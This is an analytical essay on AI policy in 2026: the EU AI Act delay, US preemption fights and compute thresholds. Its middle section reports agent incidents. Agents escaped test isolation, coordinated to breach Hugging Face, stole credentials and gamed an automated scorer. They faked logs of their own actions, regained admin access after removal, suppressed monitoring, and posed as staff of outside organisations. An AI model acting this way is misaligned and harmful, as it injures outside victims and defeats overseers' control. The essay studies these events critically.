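Most of the state activity that worries technology companies concerns present uses of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes a surge of state legislation on algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a bipartisan bill covering AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups.

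Republicans run Texas and the state's AI bill had support from both parties, so the law is useful evidence that conservative legislators will regulate AI when they can picture who it might hurt. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that the law requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The law also prohibits developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves, hurt others or commit crimes.

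Colorado had less success. In 2024 it passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, but in 2025 its legislators postponed it to June 2026 after businesses and the governor complained about the burden. Colorado had no law on frontier models that could have taken attention from it, so a legislature can evidently delay a near-term rule without being distracted by fears of superintelligence.

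### What Europe postponed

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit or deciding who receives public benefits. Companies that sell such systems will have to check their data for bias, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the software is reliable. These are the protections that critics of the focus on long-range risks most often ask for.

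The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring programs, and a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. In July 2026 EU lawmakers delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The delay will last longer for some people. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system that reaches the market before the new date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could sell the same version for years, and an applicant it wrongly rejects in 2029 might get no benefit from the rules. Frequent software updates should limit the problem, but a company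 might put off a major redesign to avoid the new duties.

EU enforcement against general-purpose AI models began on schedule. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. At first glance, this seems to fit the claim that speculative long-range risks distract from governing AI now.

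The contrast is smaller in practice. The duties for general-purpose models partly address present harms, since every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only providers of the most capable models have extra duties on large-scale risks. Enforcement had consisted mostly of asking providers questions. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

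In November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their escaped agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had no overall picture. The officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and wanted to know how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said investigations could follow. So far the frontier companies have mainly had to answer letters, while a job applicant in Paris has lost 16 months of protection.

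### Why Europe postponed it

The European Commission gave its reasons in the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025). Many countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules and the bodies that would assess products, and the technical standards weren't ready. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard turns them into something an engineer can test. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it is complying. Without a standard, the company has to guess how to comply and may have to redo the work later.

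Lawmakers repeated these reasons when they adopted the change, and said the delays had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Independent evidence supports at least one of the reasons. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that in December 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed regulators, and that appointments in eleven other countries were temporary.

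The rules for general-purpose models could go ahead because they avoided these problems. The AI Office alone enforces those rules, so they don't depend on 27 governments appointing regulators, and companies already had a code of practice to follow. The missing standards are written by European standards organizations, not the AI Office, and have to cover everything from recruitment to medical equipment. So the fact that the code was finished first doesn't necessarily mean officials cared more about frontier models.

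Late standards don't fully explain the delay. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the rules won't apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready much earlier. Fixed dates give companies certainty but may also give them more time than they need.

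Competitiveness was the other motive, and officials were open about it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release announcing the final vote, quotes a Cypriot minister calling the change a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The release traces the law to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and to a call by EU leaders in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution". Since then the Commission has proposed ten packages to loosen existing rules, on subjects that include farming, chemicals, cars, sustainability and food safety. Fear of superintelligence can't have had much to do with loosening rules in areas so far from AI.

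EU lawmakers explain their reasons for the new law in 47 recitals, none of which mentions extinction or loss of control. This is limited evidence that such risks didn't distract them from discrimination, because lawmakers who had lost interest in discrimination would be unlikely to say so. But the recitals also describe detecting and correcting bias as a "substantial public interest", and the law lets more organizations use sensitive personal data for that purpose, which suggests that lawmakers still cared about bias. A city, for example, could use such data to check whether its permit software rejects people of one ethnic group more often than others.

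The European Commission's case for the delay still has a serious gap, because it estimated the savings to companies but not the harm to people during the delay. It expected the whole package to save between €297 million and €433 million, which is less than €1 per EU resident. It made no formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, and it expected no change in the law's effect on fundamental rights because the requirements themselves would stay the same. But requirements that start later do not help a person whom a biased program rejects during the 16 months before they apply.

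So the documents support late preparation and a general wish to reduce the burden on business as explanations, but not a shift of concern towards catastrophic risks.

### A near-term rule that moved quickly

The same law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban wasn't among the measures in the European Commission's memorandum of November 2025. According to UA.News, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak initiated it after Grok, the chatbot on X, briefly generated sexualized images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the original proposal.

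Lawmakers could write this ban quickly because it needs few new standards. A company may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that will foreseeably and repeatedly make them if the company hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A general image generator is therefore legal as long as its developer has installed adequate filters and responds when people get around them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That percentage is more than twice the maximum the Commission can impose on the provider of a frontier model.

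The ban was easier to pass than to enforce. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. Victims now need investigators more than legislators' attention, and countries that haven't appointed a regulator will have trouble providing those investigators.

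### Washington and the fight over state law

The main argument in Congress has been about preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Technology companies have lobbied for it, and Trump has tried to bring it about. The Senate rejected a broad version 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

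In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered burdensome, and offered principles on child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property and censorship. According to AP, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that 50 different sets of state rules would "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", but did not complain that states were neglecting catastrophic risks.

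The most detailed proposal came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out its terms:

- Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could face penalties of $1 million per violation per day.
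- A risk would count as catastrophic at the same $1 billion and 50-person thresholds that Anthropic's later draft uses.
- For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it.
- Fraud committed with AI would carry tougher criminal penalties.

Critics who worry about distraction could point out that the bill's strictest duties concern catastrophe. But its freeze on state laws would restrict rules against catastrophe more than rules against present harms. Connecticut could still regulate AI in employment, because that is a use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be the most exposed, because they are mostly about how companies develop frontier models. The bill would still do little for someone rejected by biased software in a state that has passed neither kind of rule.

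Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft concentrates on present harms. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it includes online protections for children, liability for copying a performer's voice or likeness, and audits of high-risk systems for political bias. The draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

By the start of December, neither approach had become law. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might proceed without Obernolte, her co-author. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties,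 plans to help write bills and to advise Congress after AI incidents.

Congress has passed one notable law on a present harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. As in Europe, sexual deepfakes were easier to legislate on than discrimination, probably because almost nobody wants to defend them.

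### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 is the closest thing to a case in which talk of superintelligence took the place of law. Its title refers to "super intelligence", and the companies promised internal controls meant to stop their products from hacking outside systems. The Los Angeles Times notes that the text doesn't mention government oversight. Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing". The AI critic Gary Marcus summarized the companies' side of it as "We agree not to be regulated".

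Marcus's reading seems fair, but the accord replaced rules on frontier models at least as much as rules on hiring or fraud. Amodei and others were asking for binding law on the subject it covered. People who fear catastrophe therefore have as much reason to complain about it as people who want present harms addressed first. The accord also didn't stop anyone from enforcing discrimination law.

### Rival explanations for the missing rules

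Many places still lack rules for AI's near-term risks. Most Americans have no protection against biased hiring software beyond ordinary discrimination law, and Europeans won't get specific protections until the end of 2027. Talk of long-range risks is one possible cause of these gaps, but there are three strong alternative explanations.

| Possible main cause | What one would expect to see | What has happened |
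|---|---|---|
| Long-range talk | Near-term bills fail where catastrophe laws pass | California passed both; Colorado postponed its law with no frontier law to compete |
| Industry lobbying | Rules that cost large companies a lot fail, and cheap ones pass | Mostly fits, though 99 senators voted against what the industry wanted |
| Rivalry with China | Limits on frontier development fail, and rules on hiring survive | Poor fit; the White House has opposed both |
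| Opposition to regulation as such | Both kinds of rule fail, along with rules on other subjects | Fits the revoked Biden order and Europe's simplification drive, but not Texas |

Lobbying explains a good deal about which bills pass, though lobbyists seem to be better at softening a bill than at stopping a popular one. SB 53, which passed, is cheaper to comply with than SB 1047. Bans on sexual deepfakes, which cost respectable companies little, passed on both sides of the Atlantic. But companies also lobbied for the preemption that senators rejected almost unanimously. AP reports that Blackburn, a conservative Republican, was instrumental in defeating it.

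The argument from China is probably sincere in some cases, but it can't explain most of the gaps. A rule against biased tenant screening wouldn't slow down the training of a frontier model. The administration has also been less protective of the American lead than its rhetoric suggests. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chips concerned. In Congress, fear of China has increased support for one kind of AI law, tighter chip controls, which leaders of both parties want in the annual defence bill.

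General opposition to regulation fits more of the facts than the other explanations. Trump revoked rules on discrimination and on frontier models in a single order, and Europe delayed its AI rules as part of a programme that also covered farms and factories. But this explanation overlaps with lobbying, because companies pay for some of the opposition, and it doesn't fully account for Texas.

Talk of long-range risks may still have influenced what lawmakers wrote. The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds are set at the scale of a disaster, and a legislator who starts from them won't write a bill about tenant screening. This supports the narrower charge that some laws target the wrong harms, but it doesn't show that a tenant-screening bill would otherwise have passed.

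### Evidence that would separate them

Committee calendars would be the best evidence on whether long-range risks distract legislatures from current ones. If hearings on superintelligence replaced hearings on discrimination after 2023, time spent on discrimination should have fallen in the committees that took up superintelligence but not in similar committees that didn't. Counts of state bills by subject could provide a similar test, especially if researchers compared bills that died with bills that passed.

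Lobbying would leave different evidence. Researchers could look for it by comparing successive drafts of a bill with companies' disclosed meetings and written requests. Lobbying would be the more likely cause if a duty disappeared shortly after the companies that would have paid for it asked for its removal, and a less likely one if no company had fought the duty.

American politics will soon provide a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts from regulating AI now. In the November midterms Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and gained full control of six more states. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Talk of catastrophe is unlikely to fade in 2027, but opposition to regulation will be weaker in Congress. If bills on hiring and fraud now advance, that opposition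 was probably the main obstacle. If the new committees spend the year on self-improving AI and never schedule a hearing on discrimination, the distraction claim will look much stronger.

Committee votes will be more informative than the number of new laws, because Trump can veto bills and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Disputes over committee jurisdiction could still make the votes harder to interpret, since they could block a bill regardless of the harm it addressed. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

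Europe's high-risk rules are due to start on 2 December 2027. If lawmakers postpone them again when the standards and regulators are ready, the technical explanation for the delay will no longer be credible. Postponing the duties for frontier models as well would suggest general reluctance to regulate, while a second delay for hiring software alone would be the best evidence yet that Europe had changed its priorities.

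## Whether the long-range scenarios are still speculative

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies, tampered with records of their own work and cooperated in ways their developers hadn't intended. Some of the scenario in which people lose control of AI is therefore no longer speculative, though the part that frightens people most still is. The usual scenario combines six claims, each of which needs its own evidence: AI systems will act outside their instructions, hide what they do, coordinate with one another, resist correction, speed up their own development, and cause harm that nobody can contain.

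In September, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By that definition, losing control doesn't require superintelligence, and it can happen briefly and in one place, as it did at OpenAI in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

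Most of what is known about the attack comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one about its own agents. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who spent six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

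The trouble began on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task during routine training. The task depended on documents the agent couldn't open, and the agent kept trying to reach the internet. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein file, left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May some had reached the internet.

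Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI then missed several chances to intervene. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board during a test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

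The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on the models its customers use. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents were therefore looking for a way to pass tasks they couldn't solve honestly.

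About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues read samples of their chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. At least one stayed out because it judged the attack malicious.

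OpenAI describes the agents as searching for answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't switched on.

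The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, copied four private code repositories, and took login details and some internal data. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it found that they held login details stolen from Hugging Face. Commercial AI models had been little help to Hugging Face's investigators because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator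 from an attacker, so the investigators used an open Chinese model instead. This is a small example of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restrictions on AI can deprive defenders of tools they need.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

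### Other agents, other victims

Anthropic also disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta agents also escaped a test and reached an outside organization. The Australian government began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote to an internal server, according to *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026).

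The case linked to Google was an experiment by an outside research company, Trajectory Labs. The company says it told agents running on Gemini 4 Argon to obtain official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that in October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organization behind the benchmark. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model the agents used.

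| Agents | What they did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying and failing to abort | Read a user's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real business with a name like its fictional target's | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then backed off | Compromised those accounts |
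| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package | Real systems installed it |
| OpenAI agents in Australia | Entered government systems | Read non-public files and added others |
| Gemini 4 Argon, according to Trajectory Labs | Probed Epoch AI's site and posed as its staff | Sent 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours |

Opus 4.7's attack looks more like mistaken identity than rebellion. The Gemini agents' persistence is also less surprising than it sounds, because the experimenters had demanded it. Still, in both cases the agents could do real damage while trying to finish a task.

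Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These numbers measure different things, and OpenAI says the industry has no standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE.

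The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that tracks reports of people losing control of AI, counted an average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If people were using at least 8% more AI agents by August, incidents per agent didn't rise. Reporters had also become more interested in the subject, which could have increased the number of incidents reported.

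### A warning shot or careless engineering

Stuart Russell told a conference in India in November that significant losses of control were already happening. He noted that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure, and said something similar could easily happen in financial markets. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last.

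An essay in Breakthrough Journal offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating and the company then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a badly secured place to work. The essay compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to find out what will break. It argues that people have generalised from these tests far beyond the conditions in which the behaviour appeared.

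California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also blames OpenAI, which he sued on 16 November. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and called the Hugging Face hack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

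Hardly anyone who has examined the attack thinks the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who works there, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. So the disagreement is mostly about what would stop the behaviour.

The evidence that OpenAI was careless is strong. It knew about the message board in June and kept the test running. In the company's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that its customers' models use. That is encouraging, but if these protections cut the rate from one agent in 20 to one in 2,000, a company running a million agents would still have 500 that attack infrastructure.

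Agents learned the behaviour in training, but this doesn't count against the warnings, because Bengio and others had predicted that training would produce systems with goals their developers never intended. In one OpenAI exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack.

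Breakthrough Journal also claims that every prominent incident occurred in a setting designed to test a model's limits. This is true of the attack but not of its origins, because the agents that left notes in May were doing spreadsheet and protein tasks. According to the lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents already working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

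The two explanations lead to different predictions, which later incidents can test.

| Question | If carelessness is the main cause | If these are early signs of the predicted danger |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after companies tighten security? | Incidents fall and stay rare | Incidents fall, then return with more capable models |
| Where do incidents happen? | Mainly in tests with safeguards off | Increasingly in ordinary use |
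| Whom do agents deceive? | Automated scorers | The people supervising them |
| What happens when training stops rewarding cheating? | It largely disappears | Some of it continues, better hidden |

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who expect that better security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable. It is too early to know whether they are right. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects the cause may have been training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, an attempt to fix one problem created another that ordinary security rules would do little to prevent.

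### How far informed people differ

The incidents haven't produced agreement about extinction. Some of the best-known estimates are too old to reflect the incidents. The survey of 1,580 AI researchers was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute held its tournament in 2022.

In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is a bolder claim than the survey's earlier 10% because it has a deadline and doesn't include disempowerment. Hubinger knows more about current models than most forecasters do, but he works among people who share his fears, and this is only one person's estimate.

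The AI Futures Project's forecast of rapid self-improvement allowed up to ten years from 2025, so nothing that failed to happen in 2026 could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that forecast but may still agree with the Project about what happened in July, because the two sides disagree mainly about systems that don't exist yet.

Tokson's method of multiplying probabilities shows why. Suppose the incidents convinced the sceptic, moderate and pessimist in the earlier made-up example that an advanced system's goals had a 60% chance of conflicting with ours, but left their other estimates unchanged.

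| Forecaster | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1% | 3% |
| Pessimist | 22.5% | 27% |

The sceptic's estimate has risen thirtyfold, but the pessimist's is still 450 times higher. The sceptic and the pessimist now agree about conflicting goals, but disagree about whether anyone will build a far more capable system and whether such a system could kill everyone. The July attack provides little evidence on either question.

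### The scenario, part by part

By early December 2026, three parts of the scenario had clearly occurred in some form.

| Part | Status | Not seen in the published reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside instructions | Observed | An agent pursuing a long-term aim of its own |
| Hiding what they do | Observed against automated checks; contested against people | A long deception that fooled a developer's staff |
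| Coordinating | Observed | Agents from rival companies working together |
| Resisting correction | Contested | An agent that stayed running despite a shutdown |
| Speeding up their own development | Contested | A model that built a better successor without people |
| Harm nobody can contain | Conjecture | Damage that victims couldn't stop or repair |

In almost all these cases, the agents acted outside their instructions to finish a task they had been given. The closest thing to an exception is an earlier case from December 2025, when researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. This resembles how the AI in the paperclip story gathers resources, but an unauthorized attempt doesn't show that the system had a lasting goal.

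At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% faked small parts of those records, apparently as experiments. The agents that explained their reasons were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they made no effort to hide their reasoning, which a human reviewer could have read. But one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocuous description that a person might well have believed. The investigators also acknowledge that more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to find.

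The most striking evidence is of the agents' coordination. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's work, though these sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, so the skill was partly intended. The effort against Hugging Face also faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended.

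Whether any agent resisted correction depends on what counts as resistance. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and on 19 July a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind. The Gemini agents returned to Epoch AI's real website after the experimenters had moved them to a copy. These agents worked around obstacles, which a dangerous system would also do. But the main model and related models stopped when OpenAI shut them down. OpenAI overlooked one version until 29 July, as far as anyone has reported because of its own poor record-keeping.

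AI already speeds up some research. In the outside investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol used about $400,000 of computing to read far more transcripts than Wijk and colleagues could have covered in six days. But it also missed a large amount of data in one draft chart, and another of their AI agents reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators concluded that their AI assistants had much worse judgment than human researchers.

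Poor judgment could limit how fast AI improves itself, because the slowest part of the research holds back the rest. If people must still do a share s of the research at their old speed, and AI does the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k). With s at 20% and k at 10, research goes about 3.6 times faster. Raising k to 1,000 increases the speed-up to only about 5. A runaway process would therefore need AI to take over the remaining human work too, including choosing good questions and noticing bad answers. The July agents spent days on a check that didn't exist, which suggests they weren't ready for that work. A better model might not make the same mistake, and even a fivefold speed-up could leave regulators far behind, so the argument is more about how fast AI might improve itself than about whether it can help.

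No AI system has yet caused harm that nobody could contain. Hugging Face stopped the attack, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its stolen login details. People who expect a rogue AI may also blame one for ordinary breakdowns. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The organizations traced the problems to a network-capacity issue, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

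Harm could be impossible to contain even if it did not kill everyone. Breakthrough Journal criticizes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill billions, so extinction is too high a bar for deciding which dangers deserve attention.

Amodei forecast that by some point between March and September 2027, a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If no such attack happens by then, he could still have been right, because he predicted only the ability to carry one out. Testing for that ability would require realistic copies of large networks, isolated from the real internet far more securely than OpenAI's test was in July.

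## Which rules hold up if the forecasts are wrong

Amodei's forecast ends in September 2027, but a law that Congress passes because of it could last for decades. Companies may still have to file paperwork about swarms in 2040 even if no swarm ever threatens the internet, and the law may not cover dangers that nobody predicted. Compute thresholds are a good first test of this worry because they depend on a fairly simple assumption, that the most dangerous models will be the ones that took the most computation to train.

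### What compute thresholds were meant to catch

Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models early, ideally before anyone could use them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best available indicator of capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Training cost also rises roughly in line with compute, so a high threshold exempts most small firms.

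By one calculation, an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would need a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 10,000 would need a year to reach the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order and California's SB 53. Real training runs don't keep every chip fully busy, so they would need more chips to reach either threshold in that time.

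A developer that crosses the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Biden's order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Neither threshold prohibited anyone from training a model.

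### How efficiency weakens a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that once took C FLOP takes C / r^t after t years. With a threefold fall each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026. A model as capable as the ones that Biden's order covered could therefore now fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it would have crossed after about two years and one month.

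Estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with new experiments on small models, where the gain could be only 20-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | What took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 takes in 2026 |
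|---|---|---|
| 20-fold in ten years (small models) | 1.35-fold | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 22,000-fold in ten years | 2.7-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Half every eight months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year, as above | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the slowest estimated rate of efficiency gains, the model would still be above the EU's threshold. But that estimate is for tiny models, and the same experiments suggest that the gains are larger at the scale regulators care about.

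The gains also came in jumps. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the measured improvement came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the basis of today's language models. So a threshold might work well for years and then suddenly fail. Lowering it by a fixed percentage every year wouldn't solve this, because it would be too low before the next jump and too high after it.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. A government that set a threshold of 10^26 in 2023 would have to raise it to 6.4 × 10^27 by 2026 to keep covering only the largest models, but lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering every model above the same level of ability. The first figure is more than 1,700 times the second. Better forecasts won't close this gap, because legislators first have to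 decide whether they are worried about the most capable models of the day or about any model that can do a particular kind of damage.

The argument over Anthropic's draft bill is partly about this choice. David Sacks complained in October that the bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold.

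Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will cover more firms as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic based the bill on a framework it published in June, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the framework also has a financial test. Its rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill includes that test, very few startups will have to comply, but a small laboratory with an unusually dangerous model would also be exempt.

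### Computation after training

A model can also become more capable without more training if its user lets it work longer. Suppose a small model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software. If a user runs it 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user can easily tell which attack works by trying each one on the software. The computing used for these runs is called inference compute, and it doesn't count towards any of the thresholds.

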